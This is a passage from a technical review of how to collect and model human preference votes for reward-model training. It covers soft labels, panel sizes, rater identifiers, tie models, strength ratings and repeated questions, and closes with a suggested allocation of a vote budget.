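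| Votes per item | Matching the vote shares | Ranking items by disagreement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The model learned more about disagreement from soft labels based on three votes than from majority labels based on all hundred. Soft labels improved the model's predicted probabilities, but even with all hundred votes they raised accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.8%, which could be chance.

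Part of the quick gain in the first column needs no extra votes. Label smoothing lowers every majority label from 100% to the same smaller number. At its best setting, it produced more than half the improvement in matching vote shares, only by making the model less confident. It did not usefully improve the ranking, because it gives the model no information about which items divide people.

Ranking is harder with a small panel because three votes between two answers are either unanimous or split 2–1, so they can sort pairs into only two groups. Kohli also trained models on 990 conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes gave 90% of the improvement in matching shares and 62% of the improvement in ranking. Like a comparison without ties, this task has two outcomes, but Kohli calls the result exploratory.

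Neither task asks people to compare AI answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to tasks that do. The experiments also kept the items fixed, so twenty votes per item cost almost seven times as much as three. They don't show whether a developer should spend the extra money on new items instead. The training runs used all the available votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training, which a developer with only three votes per item could not do.

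### How to train on a handful of votes

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared ways of using votes to train image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, which Cheng and colleagues also used. With all of the roughly 50 votes per image, calibration error was 0.082 for majority labels. It was 0.019 both for soft labels and for drawing a new vote for every image on each pass through the data. Accuracy was about 87% for these two methods and 86% for majority labels.

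They then simulated panels of 5 to 50 people by drawing from each image's votes. Hard labels that changed during training did better than soft labels at every panel size. With five votes, the average loss against the full vote shares was 0.586 for soft labels, 0.560 for votes drawn at random, and 0.565 when training cycled through the five votes in a fixed order. No single difference is significant after correction for multiple tests, but five runs per setting were too few for any difference to reach significance.

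The fixed order worked about as well as random draws, so randomness doesn't seem to be the cause. A changing label may stop the classifier from memorising a vote share that is only a rough estimate. In a test with the full vote shares, keeping each drawn vote for 50 passes instead of one raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669.

The advantage may not carry over to reward models. The smallest simulated panel had five votes, and most of the images had an obvious correct label. The classifiers were also trained for 200 passes through the data, whereas developers often train a reward model for only one or two. A single pass with one drawn vote per pair would use only a fifth of the votes from a panel of five. In that case, using soft labels or training on every vote as a separate example is safer.

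### What to collect besides the winner

The design of the questions determines which statistical models a developer can use later.

| Data | Latent-class model | Item-response model | Rater mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater identifiers | Needed to estimate error rates | Needed to estimate discrimination | Needed to assign raters to groups |
| Overlapping assignments | Needed, usually with three or more votes per pair | Needed to separate close pairs from unreliable raters | Helpful, but a reward model can also link raters through similar pairs |
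| Tie option | Allows a third true label | Shows which pairs are close | Separates indifferent raters from opposed groups |
| Strength ratings | Usable, but with more error rates to estimate | Make thresholds between grades estimable | Help show how much each group cares |
| Repeated questions | Test whether dissent is random error | Separate guessers from consistent dissenters | Test whether raters have stable differences |

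#### Identifiers and overlap

Pandita and colleagues report that standard evaluations lack a persistent identifier, a code that links all of one rater's votes. Adding one would take almost no effort, because the company that collects the votes already has this information, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* points out that the code need not reveal who the rater is.

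Identifiers are of limited use if raters never judge the same pairs. Suppose 150 raters cast 200 votes each. With three votes per pair and random assignment, any two raters share 2.7 pairs on average, and with ten votes they share 12. Raters in fixed panels of three would share all 200 pairs with their own panel but none with anyone else, so an item-response model couldn't put all the raters on one scale. The developer can rotate raters between panels and give everyone the same 20 pairs. These common pairs would use 3,000 votes, a tenth of the 30,000 total.

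The number of raters involves a similar compromise. Many raters represent a population better, but each needs to cast enough votes for a model to estimate anything about that person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* bounds the gap between a model's error on the collected votes and its error across the population. For a fixed number of votes, the bound is tightest when every vote comes from a newly sampled person. With a fixed set of raters, part of the bound remains however many votes each one casts. Xu and colleagues, who estimate a discrimination for every AI judge, found that spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges can make the ranking worse, but that more judges helped when there were plenty of comparisons.

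*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM.

#### Ties and strength

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two ways to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. In the Rao-Kupper model, an answer must win by a margin α:

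P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. If α is 0.5 and the answers have equal scores, 24% of votes are ties. If A's score is 2 higher, 82% of votes are for A, 8% are for B and 11% are ties. Dropping the ties leaves A with 92% of the votes, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.4 instead of 2. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proposes a correction for this kind of bias.

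In the Davidson model, dropping ties does no such harm, because the odds of A against B among the remaining votes stay the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. A developer can tell which model fits better only by recording ties. They are common enough to matter, making up 148 of the 821 judgements (18%) in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Two AI systems of very different ability can tie on an easy question, such as naming the capital of France, so a tie doesn't show that they are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 contests between AI models and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

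Strength ratings give an item-response model information even when a panel is unanimous. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that learns the thresholds between grades from data, so developers don't have to choose them. The model's predictions were within one grade of the recorded grade about 85% of the time. That is a lenient test, because on a four-grade scale, always guessing "A slightly better" is within one grade of every vote except "B much better".

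Leaving out ties and slight preferences can cost a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 of its 821 judgements this way.

#### Repeated questions

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how to build repeats into a study. Raters judged how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Preference data need a stricter test, because on a scale without a tie, a one-point move across the middle reverses the rater's vote.

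The raters also saw pairs of identical answers, and gave them the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a preference study, identical answers should produce a tie. If the form forces a choice, identical answers reveal position bias, because raters can only choose by position on the screen.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of questions but leave open how many repeats are enough. With 1,500 repeats, or 5% of the budget, and raters who change their vote 30% of the time, the estimate of the overall rate of change has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare the rate with disagreement between different raters and so estimate how much disagreement is stable. But 150 raters would have only ten repeats each, and the estimate of an individual's rate would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise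 to be a fair basis for dismissing anyone.

A developer who wants to be able to use all three families of model could collect three votes on 7,500 pairs and ten votes on another 600, and use the remaining 1,500 votes for repeats. That covers 8,100 pairs instead of the 10,000 in the plain three-vote design. The pairs with ten votes could serve as a test set for calibration and for finding contested pairs. If the developer needs only the average preference between two systems, it is better to collect one vote per pair from many different raters.
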